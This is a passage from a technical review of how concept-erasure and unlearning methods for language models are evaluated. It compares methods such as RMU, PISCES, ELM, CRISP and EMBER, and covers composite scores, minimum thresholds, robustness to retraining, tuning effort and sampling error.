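| Concept questions | 16.1 ± 4.5 | 14.3 ± 4.3 |
| Concept questions after retraining | 52.1 ± 15.5 | 51.5 ± 11.2 |
| Similar-domain questions | 38.0 ± 4.9 | 84.1 ± 5.0 |
| MMLU | 56.9 ± 1.5 | 97.2 ± 1.7 |
| AlpacaEval | 49.5 ± 25.6 | 98.8 ± 0.9 |

The last three rows show that MEMIT badly damaged the model, even though the methods look equally good on the first two. After correction for guessing, with a baseline of about 54%, Gemma kept only about a fifth of its MMLU accuracy under MEMIT, compared with 95% under PISCES.

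MEMIT's efficacy score is weak evidence of erasure. After the edit, the model lost 84% of its correct answers on the target concepts but also 62% of those on similar subjects, so general damage may explain much of the first loss. PISCES removed about the same share of correct answers on the targets but only 16% of those on similar subjects.

The tie after retraining is also misleading, because MEMIT may have damaged the model too much for it to relearn. The Llama results support this explanation. MEMIT did less damage to Llama, which kept 93% of its MMLU score and 89% of its AlpacaEval score, and retraining brought back all the erased knowledge.

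MEMIT's margin of error on AlpacaEval is very wide. Erasing some concepts with it probably ruined the model's writing, while erasing others left it mostly intact, so the 50% average may describe few of the edited models. Evaluators should check the results for each concept before interpreting such an average.

On Llama, RMU and PISCES scored about the same on everything except robustness. They kept 8.3% and 7.7% of the baseline accuracy on concept questions, 87% and 88% on similar subjects, and about 99% on both MMLU and AlpacaEval. An evaluator with only these results would have no reason to prefer either method. After retraining, accuracy recovered to 93% of the baseline with RMU and 65% with PISCES.

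### Common patterns and their likely causes

In the table below, "high" means close to the original model's score. "Low" means close to the score of a model that doesn't know the subject, except for writing, where it means far below the original model's score.

| Concept questions | Other knowledge | Writing | Concept questions after retraining | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | High | The edit did very little |
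| Low | Low | Low | High or low | The model is broken |
| Low | Low on similar subjects, high on MMLU | High | High or low | The erasure spread to neighbouring subjects |
| Low | High | High | High | The edit suppressed the knowledge without removing it |
| Low when written, high on multiple choice | High | High | High or low | The edit blocks the answers, but the model still recognises them |
| Low | High | High in general, garbled about the concept | High or low | The concept's words disrupt the model |
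| Low | High | High | Low | The knowledge may be gone, or the retraining was too weak |

Good specificity and coherence mean little without efficacy. As a control for EMBER, Suslik and colleagues added random noise to the vectors of the same tokens. On Llama, this preserved 97% of the knowledge of similar subjects and 99% of the MMLU score, after correction for guessing. No other edit in their main comparison scored as high on either measure, but the model also kept 87% of the knowledge the edit was meant to remove.

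One edit can also show more than one pattern. On Gemma, ELM kept only 54% of the accuracy on similar subjects, which suggests that the erasure spread to them. The concept score returned to 85% after retraining, which suggests that the edit had also hidden much of the knowledge without removing it.

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) use a simpler scheme, which classifies forgetting by whether it is catastrophic and whether it is reversible. Forgetting is catastrophic if accuracy drops sharply on both the forgotten and the retained material. It is reversible if brief retraining nearly restores the original accuracy on the forgotten material. Ideally, forgetting would be neither, but they found this very hard to achieve.

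Their experiments also show that a broken model may still hold the knowledge. When they applied a long series of unlearning requests to a model, some methods made accuracy collapse on everything, and retraining then restored it. Before retraining, adversarial prompts, compression and worked examples in the prompt had all failed to recover the knowledge. A broken model can therefore pass every robustness test that doesn't retrain it. However, they often retrained on the forget set itself, which makes the recovery weaker evidence that the knowledge survived.

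The scheme has no separate category for damage to neighbouring subjects or for damage to the model's writing. An evaluator of concept erasure needs both categories, because the two kinds of damage require different repairs.

### Combining the tests into one score

Researchers who compare many settings usually want one number to rank them by. Suslik and colleagues use a harmonic mean (HM), which divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals:

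HM(x₁, …, xₙ) = n / (1/x₁ + … + 1/xₙ)

Their composite score has three parts, two of which are harmonic means themselves:

composite = HM(efficacy, specificity, coherence)

efficacy = 1 − share of concept accuracy kept

specificity = HM(share of similar-domain accuracy kept, share of MMLU accuracy kept)

coherence = HM(share of instruction-following score kept, share of fluency score kept)

Each share compares the erased model with the baseline, after correction for guessing where the questions are multiple-choice.

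The harmonic mean is most sensitive to the lowest score because a reciprocal grows quickly as a score approaches zero. A drop from 0.9 to 0.8 raises the reciprocal by only 0.14, but a drop from 0.2 to 0.1 raises it by 5. With three parts, the composite can't exceed three times the lowest score, so a method that scores 0.1 on specificity can't score above 0.3 overall.

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of average matters. It ranks eight methods on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, by the harmonic mean of forgetting, privacy and utility. The privacy score is high when attacks that detect traces of training data give similar results on the unlearned model and on a model never trained on the forgotten facts. GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, scored 0.97 for forgetting, 0.79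 for utility and 0.003 for privacy. Its harmonic mean was about 0.009, the lowest of the eight. Its arithmetic mean would be 0.59, the second highest.

The nesting in the EMBER formula also sets the weights. Efficacy counts for a third of the total, while similar-domain accuracy, MMLU, instruction-following and fluency each count for a sixth. Damage to neighbouring subjects therefore counts half as much as a failure to erase, though other evaluators might weight them differently.

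The composite gives robustness no weight, so it can rank a method highly even if everything the method erased comes back. Suslik and colleagues measured relearned accuracy only for the settings they finally chose, probably because retraining the model for every setting would have taken a lot of compute. Composite scores commonly omit robustness. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) also uses a harmonic mean, of forgetting, privacy and utility, on the grounds that strong results then can't hide a weak one. But the mean can't reveal a weakness in something it leaves out, such as robustness.

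### A ranking that reverses

The table shows how adding robustness changes Llama's averages on multiple-choice questions. It uses one ratio for coherence because the published AlpacaEval figures average the two grades. The last three rows add robustness as a fourth component, calculated as one minus the share of concept accuracy the model has after retraining.

| Step | RMU | SNMF with EMBER |
|---|---|---|
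| Concept accuracy kept | (22.8 − 25) / (84.4 − 25) = −0.04, limited to 0 | (29.1 − 25) / (84.4 − 25) = 0.069 |
| Efficacy | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0.069 = 0.931 |
| Similar-domain accuracy kept | (78.0 − 25) / (92.4 − 25) = 0.786 | (76.4 − 25) / (92.4 − 25) = 0.763 |
| MMLU accuracy kept | (62.2 − 25) / (65.0 − 25) = 0.930 | (60.4 − 25) / (65.0 − 25) = 0.885 |
| Specificity | HM(0.786, 0.930) = 0.852 | HM(0.763, 0.885) = 0.819 |
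| Coherence | 1.95 / 1.96 = 0.995 | 1.92 / 1.96 = 0.980 |
| **Composite of three parts** | 3 / (1/1 + 1/0.852 + 1/0.995) = **0.944** | 3 / (1/0.931 + 1/0.819 + 1/0.980) = **0.905** |
| Concept accuracy after retraining | (70 − 25) / (84.4 − 25) = 0.758 | (35 − 25) / (84.4 − 25) = 0.168 |
| Robustness | 1 − 0.758 = 0.242 | 1 − 0.168 = 0.832 |
| **Composite of four parts** | 4 / (1/1 + 1/0.852 + 1/0.995 + 1/0.242) = **0.55** | 4 / (1/0.931 + 1/0.819 + 1/0.980 + 1/0.832) = **0.89** |

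RMU leads SNMF with EMBER by four points on the first composite and trails it by 34 on the second. The second composite gives robustness a quarter of the weight, but any weight above about 1.5% puts SNMF with EMBER ahead when the other three parts share the rest equally.

These figures only illustrate the method, because a composite calculated from averages differs from the average of each concept's composite. For example, an erasure method might erase one concept perfectly and another not at all, without doing any damage. Its two composites are 1 and 0, which average 0.5. Averaging the efficacy scores first gives 0.5 for efficacy and a composite of 0.75.

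The question format can also change how the methods rank. The next table shows the same calculation for five methods on Llama. In the middle column, the scores for the concept and for similar subjects come from open-ended questions instead of multiple-choice ones.

| Method | Three parts, multiple-choice | Three parts, open-ended | Four parts, multiple-choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
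| RMU with EMBER | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| CRISP | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| CRISP with EMBER | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| SNMF with EMBER | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

With open-ended questions, SNMF with EMBER overtakes RMU even before the retraining test, mainly because RMU does more harm to written answers about similar subjects. The gaps in that column are too small for a firm ranking, but RMU and CRISP drop sharply in the last column. Dorna and colleagues also warn that different schemes can rank methods very differently.

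A composite can also favor methods that aim for the wrong target. In the TOFU comparison, a reference model that had never seen the forgotten facts scored only 0.31 for forgetting, while GradDiff scored 0.97. GradDiff had made the model behave unlike one that had never learned the facts. The EMBER composite avoids some of this problem because a model gets the full efficacy score when its accuracy is at chance level. But a model that doesn't know the facts can still score above the 25% expected by chance when the wrong options are implausible, and this would lower its composite score.

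### Minimum scores for each test

An alternative is to set a minimum for each test and reject any model that misses one. *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), a competition to remove sensitive content from language models, set a minimum of 0.371 for MMLU. The team SHA256 scored 0.964 for the unlearning tasks, 0.894 for resistance to an attack that detects training data, and 0.275 on MMLU, an average of 0.711. According to *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), the team that came second out of 26 scored 0.487. But the organisers disqualified SHA256 because its MMLU score was below the minimum.

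The minimum detected a broken model. *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) reports that the model had scored 0.509 on MMLU before unlearning, so after unlearning it kept only about a tenth of its above-chance accuracy. A harmonic mean wouldn't have solved the problem, because the same three numbers would still give this model 0.52, while the second-placed team would get less than 0.3. That team's score against the attack must have been below 0.15.

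Minimum scores also have faults. The MMLU minimum was 73% of the original score, but a model at that level has lost more than half of its above-chance accuracy, so evaluators should set minimums on scores corrected for chance. The results also formed two clusters, above and below the minimum, and the organisers suspected that teams had tuned their methods to stop just before reaching it. For a smaller model in the same competition, the minimum meant little because the original model already scored close to chance.

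A strict pass/fail threshold is unreliable when the test is small. With 50 multiple-choice questions, a similar-domain score of 78% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Correcting for guessing widens the margin to about 17 points, so one concept's result can't show whether a model kept 75% or 85% of its knowledge. The evaluator needs more questions or a rule that allows for chance variation.

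Minimums are most useful when applied before ranking, as Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026) show in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*. They made 234 unlearned versions of models that answer questions about images, and counted a version as collapsed if its accuracy on retained questions fell below 70%. They then compared each version with a reference model fine-tuned without the forgotten questions, adding the differences in accuracy on forgotten and retained questions.

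Among the 170 healthy models, lower accuracy on the forgotten questions usually meant a closer match to the reference. Among the 64 collapsed models, it almost always meant a worse match, because the reference still answered about four-fifths of those questions correctly. Part of this pattern arises because the measure of closeness itself includes accuracy on the forgotten questions. Even so, ranking all the models together by lowest accuracy on those questions would have favoured the collapsed ones. Dorna and colleagues similarly drop models that have lost more than 20% of their utility before testing how robust the forgetting is.

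### Plots of erasure against damage

A plot preserves information that composites and minimums discard. Gur-Arieh and colleagues put the remaining concept accuracy on the horizontal axis and the harmonic mean of all the specificity and coherence scores on the vertical axis. Each point is one setting of a method, and a star marks the goal of zero accuracy with no damage. A reader who can tolerate 20% of the original accuracy can see which method does the least harm at that level, whereas a composite would give only the setting that scores best under its weights.

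This plot also leaves out robustness. RMU and PISCES on Llama would land on almost the same spot, at about 8% on one axis and 95% on the other, even though their results differ after retraining. Plotting relearned accuracy on the horizontal axis would separate them, but the evaluator would have to retrain the model for every point.

*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) plots how much of the supposedly forgotten knowledge can still be recovered against how far general performance has collapsed. For each method, it takes five checkpoints from training and draws the smallest convex shape around them. The methods tend to get worse on one axis as they improve on the other, and none comes close to the ideal. The paper attributes the collapse to training that penalises every word in the forget set, including common ones like "get" and "do".

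### Matching the reading to the use

Minimum scores are the best choice for a children's chatbot that shouldn't discuss guns. A good MMLU result can't make up for a correct answer about how to load a pistol, so the operator needs to limit how many plain and reworded questions about guns the model answers correctly in writing. The operator should also set minimums for accuracy on similar subjects and for the quality of replies when a child mentions guns. Children can't retrain a hosted model, so suppression may be enough and relearned accuracy can have little weight. If several models pass, the three-part composite is a reasonable way to choose between them.

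A copyright claim may concern the wording of a book, which none of the four tests measures. A model can fail questions about who Lupin is and still reproduce a page, or answer questions about the plot without being able to quote a line. For such a claim, the evaluator should also use a measure such as exact memorization, which *Spectral Unlearning* defines as the share of tokens in a passage that match the model's most probable next token. Dorna and colleagues compared 12 measures on models trained with and without certain facts, and repeated the comparison after compression and retraining. Exact memorization was the second most reliable overall.

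The limit should apply to the worst passage, because an average over a book can hide one page that the model reproduces perfectly. General ability should be scored separately. If the dispute is about whether the weights still contain the book, the evaluator also needs to run the retraining test, using text that doesn't include the passages.

If the weights are openly released, anyone can retrain them, so the developer should first set a limit on relearned accuracy and then plot relearned accuracy against specificity. The limits chosen can determine which method passes. In the Llama averages, requiring at least 80% of similar-domain knowledge and at most 40% of concept knowledge after retraining leaves only RMU with EMBER, which has 84% and 37%. Limits of 75% and 20% leave only SNMF with EMBER, at 76% and 17%. RMU without EMBER fails under both sets of limits, despite its composite score of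 0.94.

A composite score always ranks some method first, even when none of them meets the limits. If the knowledge is dangerous enough that even 17% is too much, none of these five methods makes the weights safe to release.

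## Why published results for the same method disagree

Two teams can test the same erasure method and publish very different scores because they erased different subjects, asked different kinds of questions or put different amounts of effort into tuning. The table compares five protocols. Four come from the papers that introduced ELM (Gandikota et al.), PISCES (Gur-Arieh et al.), CRISP (Ashuach et al.) and EMBER (Suslik et al.). The fifth comes from a study of twelve methods by Fan et al.

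| | ELM | PISCES | CRISP | EMBER | Twelve-method study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased knowledge | WMDP biology and computer security, Harry Potter | 11 concepts | WMDP biology and computer security, Harry Potter | The same 11 concepts and 7 more | Mainly WMDP biology |
| Models | Zephyr-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama3 (8B and 70B), Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-2-7B-Chat | Gemma-2-2B-it, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B (base models) | Gemma-2-2B-it, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
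| Efficacy questions | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Multiple-choice | Both | Both |
| Specificity | MMLU, MT-Bench | MMLU, similar-domain questions | MMLU, plus a separate score for its biology or computer science questions | MMLU, similar-domain questions | MMLU, written tasks |
| Coherence | Reverse perplexity of replies about the erased subject | AlpacaEval | Graded text about the erased subject | AlpacaEval, edited tokens in other contexts | No separate test |
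| Robustness | Attack prompts, fine-tuning on the forget set | Retraining on text without the answers | No test | Retraining on text without the answers | Relearning, unrelated fine-tuning, compression, jailbreaks |

All five protocols use MMLU, but they otherwise fall into two groups. PISCES and EMBER share two models, 11 concepts, the AlpacaEval tasks and the procedure for preparing the retraining text, so their results are the easiest to compare. The other three protocols share WMDP's biology questions and a Llama model with eight billion parameters. Harry Potter appears in four of the papers, but ELM and CRISP use one set of questions while PISCES and EMBER use an unrelated set.

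### The same word for different measurements

Gandikota and colleagues use MT-Bench, a test of conversation, to measure specificity, while Gur-Arieh and colleagues use AlpacaEval, which tests much the same ability, to measure coherence. "Coherence" can also refer to either a model's output on everyday tasks or its text about the erased subject.

The term "robustness" causes more serious confusion. Gandikota and colleagues tested ELM mainly with attack prompts, but they also fine-tuned the erased Zephyr model on the original forget set. This raised its accuracy on the biology questions from 29.7% to 42.2%, compared with 64.4% before erasure. After correction for guessing, the fine-tuned model had about 44% of its original accuracy. They concluded that the knowledge could be recovered, but with difficulty. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that retraining returned models erased with ELM to 85%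 of the baseline on Gemma and 103% on Llama.

The conflict is surprising because Gandikota and colleagues trained on the forget set itself, which should make recovery easier than training on text without the answers. The models and subjects differ, so ELM may resist retraining better for virology on Zephyr. But Gandikota and colleagues' result is weak evidence that ELM resists retraining, because they report only one figure, without the learning rate or training length, and fine-tuning briefly or at a low learning rate would also produce a low figure.

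Overall scores can also mean different things. Ashuach and colleagues take the harmonic mean of five raw scores, without comparing them with the original model's. For computer security on Gemma, the original model scores 52.6, CRISP 49.0, RMU 44.8 and ELM 43.3, so a method that erased nothing would come first. This is because they calculate forgetting as 100 minus accuracy, and Gemma answered only 33.9% of these questions correctly before any erasure. It therefore starts with a forgetting score of 66, and a model that only guesses would get 75. Suslik and colleagues instead use a composite in which an unedited model scores 0.

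Earlier papers varied just as much in how they tested their methods. Fan and colleagues tabulated the tests in the original papers for the twelve methods they covered. None of those papers used written answers to test forgetting on WMDP, and four had no robustness test.

### Why RMU looks weak in one paper and strong in another

All five teams tested RMU, so its results show how the differences in protocol affect scores. Gandikota and colleagues used it on Llama3-8B-Instruct, where accuracy fell only from 71.3% to 46.2% on the biology questions and from 63.7% to 56.5% on MMLU. In the PISCES paper, by contrast, RMU did badly only on the retraining test. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept 8.3% of its original accuracy on the target concepts and 99.3% of its original accuracy on MMLU.

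The table puts RMU's results on one scale, with multiple-choice scores corrected for guessing. The MMLU figure from the PISCES paper is instead a simple ratio, but the correction would change it by less than a point.

| Paper | Model | Erased knowledge | Question format | Erased knowledge kept | MMLU kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | Zephyr-7B | WMDP biology | Multiple-choice | 14% | 97% |
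| ELM | Llama3-8B | WMDP biology | Multiple-choice | 53% | 41% |
| ELM | Llama3-8B-Instruct | WMDP biology | Multiple-choice | 46% | 81% |
| ELM | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harry Potter | Multiple-choice | 63% | 87% |
| CRISP | Llama-3.1-8B | WMDP biology | Multiple-choice | 22% | 95% |
| CRISP | Llama-3.1-8B | Harry Potter | Multiple-choice | 19% | 88% |
| PISCES | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11 concepts | Open-ended | 8% | 99% |
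| EMBER | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18 concepts | Multiple-choice | 0% | 93% |
| EMBER | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18 concepts | Open-ended | 6% | 93% |

The question format explains little of the difference. In the EMBER paper, RMU left Llama with almost no knowledge in either format, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues would probably have found a low score with multiple choice too. The format matters more on Gemma, where RMU suppressed written answers much more than multiple-choice ones.

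The subject being erased doesn't explain the disagreement well either. When Ashuach and colleagues used RMU to erase biology and Harry Potter from the same Llama model, about a fifth of the knowledge remained each time. For computer security, 55% remained, but Llama's accuracy on those questions was only 41% before erasure, 16 points above chance, so a difference of a few points greatly changes the percentage that remains.

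A third possible explanation, that RMU is less effective on Llama 3 than on Llama 3.1, can't account for why RMU's score was 27% in Fan and colleagues' paper and 46.2% in Gandikota and colleagues' ELM paper. Both papers used the same Llama 3 model and biology benchmark.

The remaining explanation is tuning. In the ELM paper, RMU did well only on Zephyr, where the erased model came from RMU's inventors. For the other models, Gandikota and colleagues tried 18 settings themselves, except for Llama3-8B-Instruct, where they reused the best settings from the base model, Llama3-8B.

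A harsher edit could also have lowered the 27% score while damaging other knowledge. The CRISP paper helps check this because it reports biology and MMLU scores for a similar base model. There, RMU left less than half as much biology knowledge as in the ELM paper and reduced MMLU accuracy far less, and a harsher edit alone wouldn't improve both.

ELM erased more than RMU in one of these two papers and less in the other. On Llama3-8B, Gandikota and colleagues found that RMU left 53% of the biology knowledge and ELM left 18%. On Llama-3.1-8B, Ashuach and colleagues found that RMU left 22% and ELM left 38%.

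Gandikota and colleagues found RMU ineffective at erasing Harry Potter from Llama-2-7B-Chat, where accuracy on questions about the books fell only from 66.4% to 51.0%. They added that a more thorough search of settings might be needed to establish the method's limits. Ashuach and colleagues later tried 200 settings for each method and used the same questions. RMU lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 74.2% to 34.2%. The models differ, so this doesn't prove that better settings existed for Llama-2, but the caution looks justified.

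### How each team chose its settings

| Paper | Settings tried for RMU | Separate choice for | Rule for choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 18 | Most models | Lowest WMDP accuracy that doesn't completely destroy MMLU accuracy |
| PISCES | 100 | Each concept and model | Highest harmonic mean of efficacy, specificity and coherence |
| CRISP | 200 | Each subject and model | Forgetting, accuracy on nearby subjects and MMLU |
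| EMBER | 144 | Each concept and model | Highest composite, with coherence measured only for the 15 leading settings |

Whether a search covers the right settings matters more than how many it tries. RMU's steering coefficient sets the length of its random target vector, and its protection weight sets how strongly training protects the retain set. Gandikota and colleagues fixed the steering coefficient at 6.5 and tried protection weights of 600 and 1,200. Suslik and colleagues tried steering coefficients from 30 to 1,000 and protection weights from 10 to 100, so the two searches had no combination in common. The short target vector and strong protection that Gandikota and colleagues used should produce a mild edit, which fits the high biology scores in their ELM paper.

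Those settings don't explain why RMU also lowered MMLU scores so much in the ELM paper. The learning rate may be responsible, since Gandikota and colleagues settled on what appears to be 0.0005 (the paper omits the minus signs in the exponents), while the highest rate Suslik and colleagues tried was 0.0003. The rule for choosing which RMU model to report probably contributed too. On Mistral-7B, the chosen model scored 27.1% on MMLU, barely above chance, and a rule that gave specificity more weight would have ruled it out.

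Unequal tuning effort within a paper is also a problem. Gandikota and colleagues first tried 18 combinations of settings for RepNoise on Zephyr, then ran a second search of 60 because the first found nothing useful. They stopped at 18 for RMU on the Llama and Mistral models. A longer search for a rival method need not take much computing time. Suslik and colleagues tuned RMU in about an hour per concept on a single GPU, and CRISP in a little over two hours.

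Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried 100 settings for every method, but they also selected features for PISCES by hand. For each concept, someone picked two to five characteristic tokens and removed unsuitable features from the candidates. The team also discarded any feature whose removal clearly lowered accuracy on a set of MMLU validation questions. RMU had no comparable step. The manual work is part of PISCES and takes under a minute per concept, but it means the study compares an automatic method with one that had human help.

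Giving every method the same settings isn't fair either, because a learning rate that suits one method may be too low for another to erase anything, or high enough to wreck the model. *GEMMU* (October 2026) points out unfair comparisons caused by shared training settings in work on multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Reusing one model's settings on another, as Gandikota and colleagues did with the two Llama3 models, carries a similar risk. It is fairer to give each method its own range of settings and a similar amount of computing time.

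Settings taken from earlier work can also weaken an add-on's results. Suslik and colleagues combined RMU and CRISP with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training technique that another group had proposed to make unlearning withstand retraining. Adding it changed accuracy after retraining by only about a point. Suslik and colleagues attribute this to the small number of weights that RMU and CRISP update, since the technique works best when training can change the whole model. But they tried only the strength that the original group recommended, so a different strength might have helped.

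### What a search without robustness favours

The PISCES and EMBER composite scores leave out robustness, so a search that uses them favours edits that hide the knowledge with little side damage. If one setting suppresses a concept with little effect on anything else, and another removes more of the concept but somewhat lowers accuracy on similar subjects, the first gets the higher score.

The 70% that Suslik and colleagues measured for Llama after RMU and retraining therefore comes from RMU tuned for something else. One of the other 143 settings may have resisted retraining better, though Deeb and Roger's results suggest the gain would be small, because facts came back even after very harsh RMU edits. Nobody has checked this for whole concepts such as golf.

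A team that cares about robustness can retrain the ten or so leading settings for each method and choose among them with a separate set of questions. This takes much less compute than retraining all 144, and it would show whether poor robustness comes from the method itself or from the search. The format of the validation questions also biases the search, because settings chosen with open-ended questions often do badly on multiple choice.

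### How much two careful tests can differ

PISCES is a rare case of a method that two papers tested on the same model and concepts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who invented it, tested it on 11 concepts, and Suslik and colleagues later tested it on eight of those. When the later team tuned it on open-ended questions, as the inventors had, Gemma kept about 23% of its accuracy on the concepts and 75% on similar subjects. The inventors' published results for the same eight concepts average 16% and 85%. PISCES therefore did worse on both measures in the later paper, even though the two teams share two members and the later one reused the original feature definitions.

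With 400 questions per test, chance could explain the seven-point gap on the concepts, but it is less likely to explain the ten-point gap on similar subjects. The later team used a different judge model, searched a different grid and divided the questions differently, and any of these could have contributed. Readers should expect gaps of this size even between papers that follow nearly the same protocol.

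### Sampling error

For a share of correct answers p on n questions, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 50 questions and an accuracy of 15%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 50), or about 10 percentage points either way. The margin is larger if the 15% is a share of the baseline accuracy. With a baseline of 62%, the raw accuracy is then 9.3%, and its margin is about 8 points. Dividing that margin by 0.62 to express it as a share of the baseline gives about 13 points.

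Averaging over 11 concepts narrows the margin, but not enough to separate the leading methods. On Gemma, Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that PISCES left 14.3% of the accuracy (±4.3) and ELM 15.0% (±4.4). If the errors are independent, the difference is 0.7 points with a margin of about 6, so by itself it doesn't show that either method erases more. Confirming a gap that small would take more than 40,000 questions. A question-by-question comparison could need fewer, because both methods were tested on the same questions, but still far more than 550. The 30-point gap on similar subjects is much too large to be due to chance.

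Even the choice of average matters more than the 0.7-point difference. PISCES left 14.3% of the accuracy on average over all questions, but 16.2% if we average the published results for the 11 concepts. The first average gives more weight to concepts that the original model knew well. Gur-Arieh and colleagues don't publish ELM's results by concept, so we can't tell from the paper which method would lead under the second average.

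Small tests also affect the CRISP paper's results. Ashuach and colleagues test for damage to knowledge related to computer security with about 100 questions, half of MMLU's high-school and college computer science questions. Llama answered 54% correctly before erasure, 55% after RMU, and 53% after either ELM or CRISP. Each method changed the score by about one question, while the margin of error is about 10 percentage points.

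### Differences between concepts

A margin of error can describe uncertainty about the questions or about the concepts, and the two margins can differ greatly in size. The ±4.3 points for PISCES on Gemma fits a calculation that treats all the questions as one large sample, which is the right margin for these 11 concepts. Predicting how PISCES will do on a new concept requires a margin that reflects how much results vary between concepts, which is about ±8 points based on the published results. The margin for accuracy after retraining, ±11.2 points, matches the spread between concepts, so the same row of the table contains both kinds of margin.

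Results for the same method can vary widely with the concept erased. After PISCES, retraining raised Gemma's golf score from 3.8% to 77% of the baseline, but its uranium score only from 37% to 42%. A team that tested only golf would report excellent efficacy and poor robustness, while one that tested only uranium would report poor efficacy and a small increase after retraining.

The choice of concepts can shift a method's average score by more than the gap between two methods. PISCES had no feature that matched uranium or pornography specifically, and it erased both badly. Without those two concepts, Gemma's average remaining accuracy on the erased concepts drops from 16% to 11%. Across all 11 concepts, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a correlation of −0.72 between how well the features matched the concept and how much accuracy remained. A team that happened to pick concepts with closely matching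 features would report better results for the same method.

These concept-level results cover only PISCES on Gemma, so they don't show whether models easily recover knowledge of golf after every erasure method or only after PISCES. Readers would need to know this to choose a method for a particular subject.

### Differences between runs

Repeating an erasure with a new random seed also changes the result. In the five-seed experiment by Suslik and colleagues, the standard deviation across seeds was as low as 0.3 points for Gemma's MMLU accuracy after some of the edits, and as high as 7.0 points for Llama's accuracy on similar subjects after CRISP.

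In the main results, which come from one seed, adding EMBER to CRISP raised Llama's accuracy on similar subjects from 76.6% to 79.2%. These results cover 18 concepts, compared with five in the seed experiment, which should average out some of the variation. Even so, if the concepts vary independently, the seed alone could make two single runs differ by up to about 8 points, so the 2.6-point gain isn't reliable. After retraining, CRISP averaged 50.2% with EMBER and 74.2% without it across the five seeds, and neither varied by much more than 3 points, so that benefit is reliable.

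A margin of error calculated from the questions doesn't include variation between runs. A team that runs each method once can report a narrow margin of error and still get a different ranking when it runs them again.

### What to report

A team that publishes a comparison should include:

- **Models:** the exact version, whether it is a base or chat model, and the original model's raw score on every test.
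- **Questions:** the number per concept, their source, the format and the full text, with the judge model and its prompt for written answers.
- **Measurements:** what each heading covers, such as whether "coherence" means everyday tasks or text about the erased subject.
- **Settings:** every value tried for every method, the number of combinations, the computing time and the rule for choosing, including the format of the validation questions.
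- **Reused and manual work:** any settings carried over from another model, any erased model downloaded from its inventors, and any step that a person did by hand for one method only.
- **A check on rival methods:** each rival's result in its inventors' own test, next to the new team's result in the same test.
- **Retraining:** the text, learning rates and number of passes, with the original model's score after the same training.
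- **Results by concept:** raw scores for every method before and after retraining, so that readers can average them in their own way.
- **Uncertainty:** separate figures for questions, concepts and seeds, and a margin for the difference between two methods as well as for each score.
- **Erased models:** the edited weights, where releasing them is safe, so that another team can run its own questions on them.
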